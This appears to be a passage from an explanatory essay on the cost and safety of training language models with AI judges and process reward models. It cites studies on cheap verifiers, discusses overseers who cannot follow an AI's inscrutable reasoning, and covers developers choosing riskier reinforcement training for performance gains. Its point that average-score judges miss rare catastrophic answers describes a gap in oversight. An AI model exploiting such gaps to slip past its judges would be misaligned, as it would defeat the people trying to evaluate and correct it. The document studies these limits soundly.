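A learned judge also takes compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that training with a process reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution, uses part of the compute budget that could have gone to a larger model, more attempts or longer training. Comparisons that report only the total don't show this division. The paper concludes that the best division depends on the size of the model, the budget, the kind of reward and the goal, so the compute used for step-by-step judging needs to be justified but isn't ruled out.

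Using AI judges to train models can be inexpensive, with little loss in performance. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used various AI judges to supply the reward for models trained on medical, legal and financial questions, where a program can't simply check the answer. Two inexpensive choices of judge cut the estimated cost of grading by 98.8 to 99.7 per cent, compared with grading by leading models. The resulting models scored on average 1 to 3 points below those trained with the best judge tested. Judges that agreed more closely with the leading models didn't consistently produce better models.

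That helps keep costs down, but it is less clear that it helps safety. The experiment measured the average quality of answers, which would hardly change if a judge missed one disastrous answer in 10,000. A developer who wanted to use approval to prevent catastrophes would have to pay for a judge good enough to catch those rare answers, and Plesner and colleagues didn't test what that would cost.

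Spending less on judges doesn't help when the overseer can't follow the AI's reasoning at all. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a way to build a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can either approve the design and judge it by its results, or refuse and permanently give up many things the AI could have done for them.

There seems to be no public case of a leading developer measuring such a loss and accepting it to stay with imitation or approval. MONA and the training on documents about well-behaved AI were research projects, not product decisions. Olmo 3's developers could have stopped after preference tuning, the safer kind of training. That would have been cheaper, quicker and less work, saving about 96,000 processor-hours on their large reasoning model. They went on to the less safe kind because it made the model better,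 and Morrison and colleagues consider the gains worth the cost.
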